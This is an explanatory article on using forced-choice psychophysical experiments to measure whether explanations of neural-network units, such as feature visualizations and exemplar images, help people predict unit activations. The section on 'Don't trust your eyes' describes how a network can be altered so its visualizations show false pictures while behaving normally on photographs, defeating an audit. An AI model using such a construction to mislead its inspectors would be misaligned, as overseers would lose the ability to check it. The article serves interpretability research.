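# Human psychophysical experiments for evaluating interpretability, and how to design them for text explanations of language models

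## What psychophysics measures, and why it was applied to neural networks

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how a physical stimulus, such as a weight in the hand or a dim light, relates to a person's judgment of it. Gustav Fechner named the field in 1860. Much of the work since then has consisted of repeatedly asking people very simple questions whose right answers the experimenter already knows.

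Since 2020, researchers have applied the same methods to artificial neural networks. They show a person an explanation of one part of a network, ask which of two new inputs that part will respond to more strongly, and compare the answer with what the network computes. The score measures how well people can predict the network's behavior from the explanation, regardless of whether they like or believe it.

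Before that, researchers mostly judged explanations by intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described this practice as "you'll know it when you see it". They thought it was reasonable up to a point, since people have to understand the explanations, but it gave no way to compare one kind of explanation with another. Pictures of what a network supposedly detects were especially doubtful, because a good-looking picture is weak evidence about the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, worried that the published pictures were hand-picked and that researchers had added constraints to make noisy images look better.

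### Units, activations and explanations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many arithmetic steps arranged in layers. A unit is any component whose response to an input researchers can express as a single number, called its activation. A unit can be an artificial neuron or a channel of a vision network. A channel applies one filter at every position in the image, and researchers commonly average its responses across positions to get one number.

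A direction is also a unit. If a layer has N neurons, their activations for an input x form a list of N numbers, f(x), which is also a point in N-dimensional space. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) treats each neuron as the direction that picks out its own entry in the list. Any other direction u also has an activation, f(x)·u, found by multiplying f(x) and u entry by entry and adding the products.

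An explanation of a unit is anything meant to show a person which inputs activate it strongly. It can be a few exemplars, which are real inputs from a dataset that activate the unit strongly, or a feature visualization, which is a synthetic image optimized to do so. For language models, it is often a written description, such as "responds to names of rivers".

Sentences like that do not fit many units, because these units respond to several unrelated things, such as cars and cats. Such units are called polysemantic. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that natural data contain more useful properties than a layer has neurons, so training represents the properties as directions that are not at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer of two neurons has to distinguish three kinds of photograph, and that cars produce the activations (0.8, 0.6), cats (0.8, −0.6) and horses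 (−1, 0). The first neuron gives 0.8 for both cars and cats, so no short phrase will describe it well. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), a car scores 1, a cat 0.28 and a horse −0.8, so this direction detects cars fairly well. The cat still scores above zero because a two-neuron layer cannot hold three directions that are all at right angles to each other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small auxiliary network that takes a layer's activations a and computes from them a much longer list of numbers h, then tries to rebuild a as a sum of directions, each weighted by one entry of h. In its basic form, training minimizes

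‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ|hᵢ|

where â is the rebuilt version and λ sets how heavily the second term counts. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second pushes most entries of h to zero, so that only a few are active for any given input. Each entry is a latent, and the hope is that each latent stands for one property of the input.

Nothing in the formula for a sparse autoencoder refers to meaning, so we can only hope that its latents are easier to understand than neurons. When Klindt and colleagues looked for interpretable directions in an image network, simple clustering did better than a sparse autoencoder on their automatic index of interpretability. Researchers therefore need to measure whether latents are easier to understand, and to choose carefully what they ask people.

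### Forced choice and response bias

Psychophysics studies judgments such as which of two weights feels heavier. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person holds a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other. The 20-gram weight usually feels heavier, but over many repetitions the 18-gram weight sometimes does, because the sensation contains random noise. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, assumes that each stimulus produces a noisy internal value and that the person bases the decision on that value.

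When an experimenter presents one stimulus at a time and asks for a yes or a no, each person has to decide how strong the evidence must be before saying yes. This cut-off is called the criterion, and it varies between people. *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of teaching notes by Georgeson at the University of Birmingham, gives an invented example. Doctors say "tumour" for 80% of the X-rays that contain one and 20% of those that don't. A machine says it for 98% and 38%. Both are right 80% of the time, but their sensitivity differs. Sensitivity is written d′ and in this task equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. It is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine is better at telling the two kinds of X-ray apart, but it says yes too readily, which lowers its accuracy to the doctors'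 level.

Asking people to rate explanations has the same weakness, and there is also no correct rating to compare their answers with. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes rating tasks in which every trial contains either a signal or noise, so the experimenter can work out the rater's criterion and remove its influence. But when someone rates an explanation four out of five for clarity, the experimenter can't tell whether the rater is generous or well informed.

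Forced choice avoids the criterion. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), the participant sees two stimuli, together or one shortly after the other, and must say which is the signal. For a network, the stimuli are two new inputs, called queries, one of which activates the unit more than the other. UNSW's *Alternative designs* explains that the person only has to compare two internal values and choose the larger. A general readiness to say yes raises both values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A task with two possible responses is a 2AFC only if it presents two stimuli. "Does this sentence activate the unit, yes or no?" presents one, so it is a yes/no task and still depends on a criterion.

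In a forced choice, people may still favour the left-hand option or the later one, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias, so experimenters shuffle the positions. Forced choice also needs more trials to estimate a threshold precisely. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) cites findings that, with the same number of trials, threshold estimates from yes/no tasks have only 25–50% of the spread of those from forced choice. Most laboratories accept the extra trials because forced choice removes the effect of each person's criterion for answering "yes".

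### From percent correct to d′

With m alternatives, random guessing gives 1/m correct on average, or 50% in a 2AFC task. The actual chance level is the score a person can reach with no information about the unit, and it can be higher. If the inputs that strongly activate units also tend to be more vivid photographs or longer sentences, a participant who always picks the more vivid photograph or the longer sentence will score above 50% without any explanation. Experimenters can measure this level by testing some participants without the explanation.

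Accuracy above chance converts into d′ by a short argument, which lecture slides from NYU set out. Let the internal value for the stronger query vary around d′ with a standard deviation of 1, and the value for the weaker query vary around 0 with the same spread. The participant is right whenever the first value exceeds the second. Their difference has a mean of d′ and, since the variances of independent quantities add, a standard deviation of √2. The proportion correct p is therefore the share of the bell curve that lies below d′/√2, and turning this round gives

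d′ = √2 · z(p)

In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants were right 82% of the time when the explanation was a set of synthetic images and 92% when it was a set of natural ones. The corresponding z values are 0.915 and 1.405, and multiplying them by 1.414 gives a d′ of about 1.29 for synthetic images and 1.99 for natural ones. A d′ of 1 corresponds to roughly 76% correct.

Converting accuracy to d′ is useful because the same gain in percentage points can reflect different gains in sensitivity. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.36 to d′, while going from 82% to 92% adds 0.69. The conversion assumes that noise is normally distributed with equal spread for both queries, and that participants favour neither position. Converting a mean accuracy also gives a different result from averaging individual d′ values. For example, two participants at 70% and 94% have d′ values of 0.74 and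 2.20, which average 1.47, but their mean accuracy of 82% converts to 1.29. A d′ computed from a group's mean accuracy is therefore best treated as a rough conversion, not as the sensitivity of a typical participant.

### Difficulty, practice and lapses of attention

The psychometric function is the curve of accuracy against difficulty, and a single accuracy figure is one point on it. In a 2AFC task, accuracy starts at 50%, where the two stimuli do not differ, and rises towards 100% as the difference grows. For a unit, the difference is the gap between the activations that the two queries produce, and an experimenter makes the task harder by choosing less extreme queries. Two explanations can both give near-perfect accuracy when one query activates the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all, but still differ in accuracy in the middle of the range, where most ordinary inputs lie.

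People rarely reach 100% even on trivial trials, because their minds wander. *Sit still and pay attention*, on psychophysical tests with children, notes that the procedures are often long and repetitive, and that a person who has drifted off may forget what the question was. The answer on such a trial, a lapse, has nothing to do with the stimulus. May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, describe the usual correction, which treats the participant as guessing on a fraction λ of the trials:

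p(x) = ½ + ½(1 − λ)·F(x)

Here x is the difference between the stimuli and F rises from 0 to 1. Half of the guesses are correct by chance, so a lapse rate of 5% caps accuracy at 97.5%. If the fit leaves out λ, one lapse on an easy trial may badly flatten the curve. Lapses also lower d′. A participant who scores 92% when attentive but guesses on one trial in ten will score 87.8% overall, and the estimated d′ falls from 1.99 to 1.65. An experimenter who didn't know about the guessing would attribute the drop to the explanation.

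Experimenters can't see lapses directly in the data, so they add catch trials, which are easy enough that anyone paying attention should get them right. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes using errors on these trials to estimate the lapse rate. Studies that recruit participants online often also exclude people who fail too many. (In older detection experiments, "catch trial" means a trial with no signal.) Experimenters also run practice trials at the start and leave them out of the analysis, so that misunderstandings about the task or the buttons don't count as failures of the explanation.

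### Faithful, plausible and simulatable

Doshi-Velez and Kim used the name "forward simulation" for predicting a model's output from an explanation before anyone tried this on single units. A person receives an explanation and an input, and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If a network labels a husky as a wolf, the correct answer is "wolf". They also proposed a task called "binary forced choice", in which people choose the better of two explanations. Despite its name, this task collects opinions about explanations and doesn't test whether people can predict the model.

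The two tasks give different results when an explanation is convincing but wrong. Suppose a unit in a language model responds to exclamation marks, and the texts that activate it most strongly are "Thank you so much!", "Thanks a million!" and "We are so grateful!". Someone explains the unit as "responds to expressions of gratitude". This explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it does not correctly describe what the unit does. Readers will rate it highly because it fits every exemplar. Participants in a 2AFC might have to choose whether "Thank you for your letter" or "The bridge is closed!" activates the unit more. The explanation will lead them to choose the sentence about the letter, although the one about the bridge produces the higher activation.

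Simulatability is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Here it depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter picks. The false explanation yields the right answer for "Thank you all!" against "The bridge is closed." It would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up only of such pairs. Conversely, a complete table of a unit's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict the unit's behaviour from it.

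*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the classic statement of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to tell whether the explanation is faithful.

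Jacovi and Goldberg's rule still allows some experiments on people, although a loose reading would forbid them all. They discuss forward simulation, in which participants use an explanation to make decisions that a researcher can then compare with the model's. The participants are not asked to grade the explanation.

Another of their warnings does apply to these experiments. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though every explanation is false by design. Such explanations would also help users in forward simulation, because a user who knows the true answer and sees punctuation highlighted can infer that the model got it wrong. This is possible because each explanation is tested on the same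 input it was produced for. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three earlier studies that used the same data points for explaining and for testing. An explanation of a unit that is written before anyone chooses the queries cannot leak their answers in this way.

If attentive participants apply an explanation correctly and keep getting the wrong answer, the explanation is false for those inputs. An explanation that keeps leading them to the right answer may still be false for other inputs, as with gratitude and exclamation marks, so the queries have to include cases in which a wrong explanation would fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general condition that passing a check supports an explanation only if the check could have refuted it.

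Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation simplifies the model, so even a good one will differ from it on some inputs, and a test that rejects an explanation for a single counterexample would reject every method. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. Accuracy on a stated range of queries can be one such measure, provided the range includes the inputs on which rival explanations disagree.

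## 2020 to 2021: do synthetic images help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to test feature visualization, then one of the most popular ways of explaining what a unit in an image network responds to. They included natural photographs only as a baseline and were surprised when participants did better with them. How much this result counts against feature visualization depends on what its proponents had claimed, and they had claimed more than that it helps people match pictures.

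### How feature visualization works

An image network consists of differentiable operations, so software can calculate, for every pixel, how much a unit's activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. Feature visualization starts from random noise, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

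x ← x + η·∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, ∇a(x) is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Training a network uses similar arithmetic, but feature visualization changes the image instead of the network's weights. The finished image activates the unit far more strongly than any photograph does, about ten times as strongly in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

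In this bare form, the method mostly produces noise, with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), whose method the later experiments tested, calls the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that people hardly notice but that alter a network's output.

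Researchers therefore regularize the image, which means adding constraints that push it towards something a person can recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such constraints because earlier images had been hard to make out. A simple option is to maximize a(x) − λR(x) instead of a(x), where R(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This removes noise but also penalizes real edges. Another option is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Some researchers instead restrict the search with a second network trained to generate realistic images. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

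Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each image. At every step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also adjusted spatial frequencies and uncorrelated colours instead of individual pixels, which reduced the noise further.

Optimizing an image to activate a unit needs a justification, because searching a dataset for images that activate it is much easier. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization isolates what makes a unit respond, whereas photographs also contain whatever usually accompanies it. Dogs' eyes, for instance, nearly always appear with the rest of a dog's face, so the photographs that most activate an eye detector may look just like those that most activate a dog-face detector. An image optimized for the eye detector need not include the rest of the face.

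They also acknowledged that an optimized image can mislead. One of their images seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then generated several images at once, adding a diversity term that rewards the images for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the unit now appeared to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But these interpretations still relied on researchers' own judgments of the images. Borowski and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether such images help people predict a unit's response.

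### The matching experiments

In their laboratory, each participant sat in a dark booth with their chin on a rest, 60 centimetres from a screen. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activate a channel very strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it very weakly. The references were either all synthetic or all photographs. Two more photographs, the queries, appeared in the middle, and the participant chose which one also activates the channel strongly. They answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3 under that query to show how confident they were. There was no time limit. After the click, a green box marked the correct query, so participants could learn during the experiment. People without a background in machine learning heard a simpler version of the instructions, in which a "computer program" has "favorite images".

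The channels belonged to Inception V1, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. For each channel, Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated it. The weak query was always one of the bottom 20 and the strong query one of the top 110. They made the task this easy to estimate an upper limit on what the references can convey. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well people can predict the channel's response to the many photographs in between.

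In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural ones (margins are two standard errors). With no references they were close to chance, so the queries alone did not reveal the answer. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references.

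The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts. It covered 80 channels and varied the reference images. Participants shown a single strongly activating image scored 65 ± 5% if it was synthetic and 73 ± 4% if it was a photograph. More references helped, and so did adding weakly activating ones, but both changes helped more when the references were photographs. Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), although a modest difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small.

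Hand-picking channels made little difference to performance. Borowski and colleagues or Olah's team had selected nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment because their visualizations looked interpretable. Participants did slightly better on these, but the difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or for natural ones (p = 0.59). Pooling the two kinds gave a significant effect (p = 0.035), so hand-picking may have a small benefit. Photographs also had an advantage on the hand-picked channels, so the selection of channels can't explain that advantage.

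A year later, the same group repeated the comparison online with 260 crowd workers (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). This time each person saw only one kind of reference. The table gives the scores from the three experiments when participants saw nine strong and nine weak references.

| Experiment | Participants | Synthetic references | Natural references |
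|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first | 10 experts | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Laboratory, second | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Online | 260 crowd workers | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every experiment, and the gap was larger in the later ones. The 82% for synthetic images in the abstract of the 2020 paper is the highest of the three synthetic scores and comes from the smallest group. The channels and the procedure also changed between experiments, so it isn't clear why the score for synthetic images fell so much further than the score for photographs.

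One objection is that the comparison was unfair because the queries were photographs, which other photographs resemble more closely than synthetic images do. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images, and that proponents of synthetic images had presented their departure from natural images as a strength. This is a good answer if the question is which references are more useful. But the closer resemblance also suggests that participants could do well by matching appearances. Someone who sees nine striped fabrics and picks the striped query doesn't need to know whether the channel responds to stripes, to fabric or to something that tends to accompany both.

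Participants' comments afterwards fit this. They mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. A few said that the weakly activating references were crucial, because once they recognised the weak query they could choose the other one by exclusion. This shortcut became important in later research. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials themselves and report that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

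Difficulty also varied widely between channels. Everyone answered correctly on some channels that respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. For one channel, only four of the ten participants were right with synthetic references, while nine were right with photographs. For another, synthetic references worked better. In both cases, the less helpful references were a very mixed set of images.

Participants also rated, on a scale from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as an explanation of photographs that activate the same channel. The average was about neutral and individual ratings varied widely, even though all three channels in this part of the study were hand-picked for interpretability. The same people predicted well above chance with the synthetic images, so the ratings alone could have wrongly suggested that the images were no help.

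### Hiding part of the image

Reviewers and audience members who commented on the first study asked about what causes a unit to respond. Proponents of feature visualization had said that it isolates this cause, but matching whole photographs hardly tests that claim. For example, if the queries are a dog and a truck, someone who thinks the unit responds to dogs' eyes and someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will both correctly choose the dog.

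Suppose the queries are two copies of the same dog photograph, one with the eyes covered and the other with the hindquarters covered. The first person expects the copy with visible eyes to produce the higher activation. The second has no such reason to prefer it and may well choose the other copy if it shows more of the dog. Because the copies are otherwise identical, participants can't rely on a general resemblance to the references and have to know which part of the image the activation depends on. Predicting the effect of an intervention is therefore a stricter test than matching, and Zimmermann and colleagues treat it as the core of causal understanding.

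The researchers started with photographs that activated a channel very strongly, and covered part of each with a square 40% as wide as the image, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Software tried the square in every position and kept the two copies of each photograph with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw the original photograph, the two copies and nine strongly activating reference images, and had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

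There were five versions of the experiment, and each crowd worker took part in only one:

- synthetic references
- natural references
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic references
- natural references with everything blurred except the patch that matters most to the channel
- no references

The experiment covered 18 channels, and 323 crowd workers took part. Zimmermann and colleagues analysed only the 50 workers in each version who passed five checks. To pass, a worker had to get all four practice trials in a block right within five attempts, answer at least two of three catch trials correctly, spend a plausible amount of time on the instructions and on the whole experiment, and not always click on the same side. Workers in the version without references did not need a perfect practice block, because practice trials have no obvious answer without references. The two lead authors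 also completed every trial in every version, to show what people who fully understood the task could achieve.

Crowd workers scored 67 ± 4% with synthetic references, 66% to 67% with the three other kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% with none. All four kinds were significantly better than no references, but none was significantly better than the others. The experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so careless clicking can't explain the low scores.

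Without references, people were right 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so something else must have helped them. The photographs themselves contain clues, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested how accurate simple rules based only on those clues would be. One rule was to choose the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, as judged by three of the paper's authors. Another was to choose the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. Both rules were right about 63% of the time without using any information about the channel. Two other rules, choosing the copy with the square further from the centre and using a model of where people tend to look, were less accurate.

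So the best references improved on a simple rule by only about four points, and even that may overstate the improvement. The 63% for the main-object rule is the average of the three authors' individual scores. When the majority of the three decides each trial, the rule reaches 70 ± 2%, higher than the crowd's score with any kind of reference. Comparing a vote with single participants isn't quite fair, because voting cancels out some individual errors. Still, someone who knows nothing about a channel can evidently guess much of the answer from the photograph.

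The task itself could be at fault, because the square has a fixed size and shape and may not neatly cover whatever drives the channel. If the cause is spread across the whole image, moving the square makes little difference and no explanation could help much. Accuracy did tend to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies. It also varied between channels, with participants doing well on one that seems to respond to yellow and black and scoring clearly below chance on another.

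A photograph with a plain square in it may also no longer be a natural input. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of images. This test is lenient, but the result makes it unlikely that the square drastically disrupts the network.

These weaknesses affect all kinds of reference alike. They could hide a small advantage of synthetic images, especially with margins of three to five points on each score, but they give no reason to believe one exists. Proponents had claimed that optimized images reveal causes better than photographs do, but the two kinds of image were about equally good on the one task that tested this directly.

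### Visualizations that mislead

Participants in these experiments saw visualizations from an ordinary network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that one can build a network whose visualizations are false. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They wanted a new unit, A, that responds to photographs just as F does but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut.

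To get one, they trained a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of the optimization. The distinction is easy, because the optimization starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, and E was right 99.49% of the time. They then defined

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is a number at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1. The first term is then max(0, D − k), which is 0, and the second term is F. During feature visualization E is 0, so the first term is D and the second is max(0, F − k), which is 0. Gradient ascent on A is therefore gradient ascent on D, and ends with a picture of a doughnut.

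Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole final layer of Inception V1. They could shuffle the visualizations among the units, or replace them with other pictures such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. Optimized images produce much larger activations than photographs do, so this method adds components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph can cause. They used this method to give all 512 channels in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

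This requires somebody to tamper with the network, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that such a scenario may rarely be plausible. It would matter if, say, a regulator used feature visualization to audit a company's model. But they mainly wanted to show that a network can process photographs and optimized images in entirely different ways, and then to check whether this also happens in a network that nobody has manipulated.

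They randomly chose ten output units of the normal Inception V1. Each unit stands for one ImageNet category, so what it is meant to detect is known. At each layer, they compared the activations produced by a unit's visualization with those produced by photographs of the same category. They scaled the correlations so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different categories. In roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third.

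Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail this test, using two further collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same category in these collections still produced much more similar activations than the visualizations and the ImageNet photographs did.

It is less clear how far this applies to the human experiments, which used channels from inside the network rather than output units. A difference in the early layers may also be harmless, since a picture can have strange colours and lines and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because channels there are supposed to respond to parts of objects. A visualization could also pass the test and still mislead viewers. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, the visualization of a grass detector might show cows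 in a meadow that are lifelike enough to pass, and viewers would wrongly conclude that it detects cows.

### Why no guarantee is possible

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better version of the method could be reliable. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. A perfect feature visualization gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, f_max and f_min. The viewer then predicts the unit's activation for other images. One crude strategy is to always predict the midpoint between f_max and f_min, which is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error.

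The proof uses two units with the same visualization but different behaviour. Their input is an image with a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. The second unit's activation climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Black gives the minimum and white gives the maximum for both units, so a viewer may see the same visualization for both. But a mid-grey pixel gives 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so any prediction will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. A guess about whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum will also be wrong for one of them.

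Neural networks can easily compute both functions, so the counterexample is an ordinary case. A guarantee is possible only if the viewer already knows that the function is extremely simple, such as a straight line in one variable.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the same reasoning applies to strongly activating photographs, because they too only show where the activation peaks. The theorem therefore can't explain why photographs did better in the experiments. Their test on the normal network suggests a more likely explanation, which is that reference photographs at least pass through the network in the same way as the photographs people have to judge.

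According to the theorem, nobody can reliably tell whether an image is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Participants in the first laboratory experiment still scored 82%, partly because they had an easier task. They chose between two photographs from opposite ends of the range, while the theorem covers any image.

More importantly, the theorem rules out a guarantee across all possible functions, whereas the experiment measured success on particular units of one trained network. Viewers may happen to interpret the pictures in a way that suits those units. If so, the same interpretation fails for other possible units with the same visualizations, and viewers can't tell from the pictures which kind of unit they are looking at. Geirhos and colleagues say that an observer who does well above chance on one function must do well below chance on another. Observers would presumably do well below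 chance on the paper's unit A. Nobody has run the experiment, but if participants saw its visualization and had to choose between photographs of feathers and of a doughnut, most would surely choose the doughnut and be wrong.

It is an open question whether ordinary training tends to produce units that suit human viewers, and no theorem about all possible functions can answer it. The laboratory results suggest that training often did produce such units in Inception V1, at least for extreme queries. Geirhos and colleagues investigated whether the units' simplicity could explain this. They started from photographs that already activate a unit strongly, continued with gradient ascent, and measured how sharply the path turned. They compared these measurements with human scores for 84 units from a later study and found that people did better on units whose paths turned less in the first few steps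 (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores (0.02). They describe the evidence as preliminary.

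## 2023: nine vision models compared, and what happened when the task got harder

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 tested channels from a single network, Inception V1, and the matching tasks used only photographs from the two ends of a channel's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine networks, and for two of them also used photographs from further inside the range. We learn more about what this kind of experiment measures from the less extreme photographs than from the comparison between networks.

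### The nine networks

Inception V1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet, was almost ten years old by then. Newer networks might have been easier to interpret for two reasons. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, which could mean that they rely on the same features as people. Larger networks also have more units, so each unit may not need to represent several features.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose networks that differ in four ways:

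| What varies | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Architecture | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, which differ in width and depth; ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, which use different building blocks |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs, against CLIP versions of both, trained on 400 million images |
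| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to resist adversarial examples |

In some of these comparisons, the models differ in more than one way. A CLIP network learns to match images with captions instead of naming categories, so its training task differs as well as the amount of data. ConvNeXt-B is larger than GoogLeNet and also has a much newer design.

The researchers took 84 units from each network. They chose each unit by picking a random layer and then a random unit within it, because sampling from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more units. They left out the first convolutional layers, whose filters people can inspect directly.

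The researchers chose 84 units per network based on a pilot study in which the two lead authors and other members of their laboratory did the task themselves. Their scores for GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers judged that a difference of this size would matter in practice and calculated that they needed 86 units per network to detect it reliably. They also wanted 30 answers per unit, to keep the standard error of each unit's score below 10 points. With 40 trials per person, 86 units would have required 64.5 participants, so they used 84 units, which required exactly 63.

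### Participants and screening

The trials followed the earlier design, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating references and two photographs as queries. Participants chose the query that better matched the references on the right, which required no knowledge of neural networks. Each unit had ten different trials, each answered by three people. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, but this feedback could not teach them about a particular unit because nobody saw the same unit twice.

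The researchers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They admitted only workers from six English-speaking countries who had at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%. Everyone did at least 5 practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with 5 obvious catch trials. A participant's answers counted only if he or she:

- got all the practice trials right within a few attempts (two according to the main text, three according to the appendix)
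- spent at least 15 seconds on the instructions
- answered at least four of the five catch trials correctly
- took between 135 and 2,500 seconds overall
- chose the same position, upper or lower, in no more than 90% of trials
- had not taken part before

The researchers recruited participants until 63 had passed the checks for each combination of network and kind of reference. They report more than 1,900 participants and 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed every check. They rejected the other 57,310 (43%), including 10,570 that failed only because a technical fault had let some workers take part twice.

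Such strict screening makes it unlikely that careless clicking explains low scores. It may also make the scores slightly overestimate how well people in general can do the task, because attentive people who are bad at matching images can also fail the practice trials and be excluded from the average.

### Larger networks were no easier to interpret

With natural references, participants were right roughly 80% of the time for all nine networks, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

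The experiment could have missed a small benefit of scale. If the scores of units within a network have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the pilot, the difference between two networks' mean scores has a standard error of 15 × √(2/84), or about 2.3 points. The experiment could then easily miss a real difference of three or four points, but would be unlikely to miss one of ten. Zimmermann and colleagues say only that they found no practically relevant differences.

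They also checked whether networks that classify photographs more accurately are easier to interpret. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to participants' scores with natural references. With synthetic references, scores were lower for the more accurate networks.

An average over a whole network can hide opposite changes in different layers. In the CLIP version of ViT, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between depth and score, compared with 0.26 in the ordinary ViT. For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.39 with CLIP training and 0.16 without. Training on very large datasets may therefore make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder, but two pairs of networks are too few to establish this.

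Zimmermann and colleagues also assumed that single channels and neurons are the right things to explain. A larger network could represent its features more clearly along directions that combine many units, and a test of single units would not detect this. Participants scored well above chance, so single units are not meaningless, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features.

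### Synthetic images again

Feature visualizations were hard to compare across networks because researchers had tuned the method for GoogLeNet, and the best settings vary greatly between networks and even between units in the same layer. With fixed settings, a network could score badly just because its pictures were poor.

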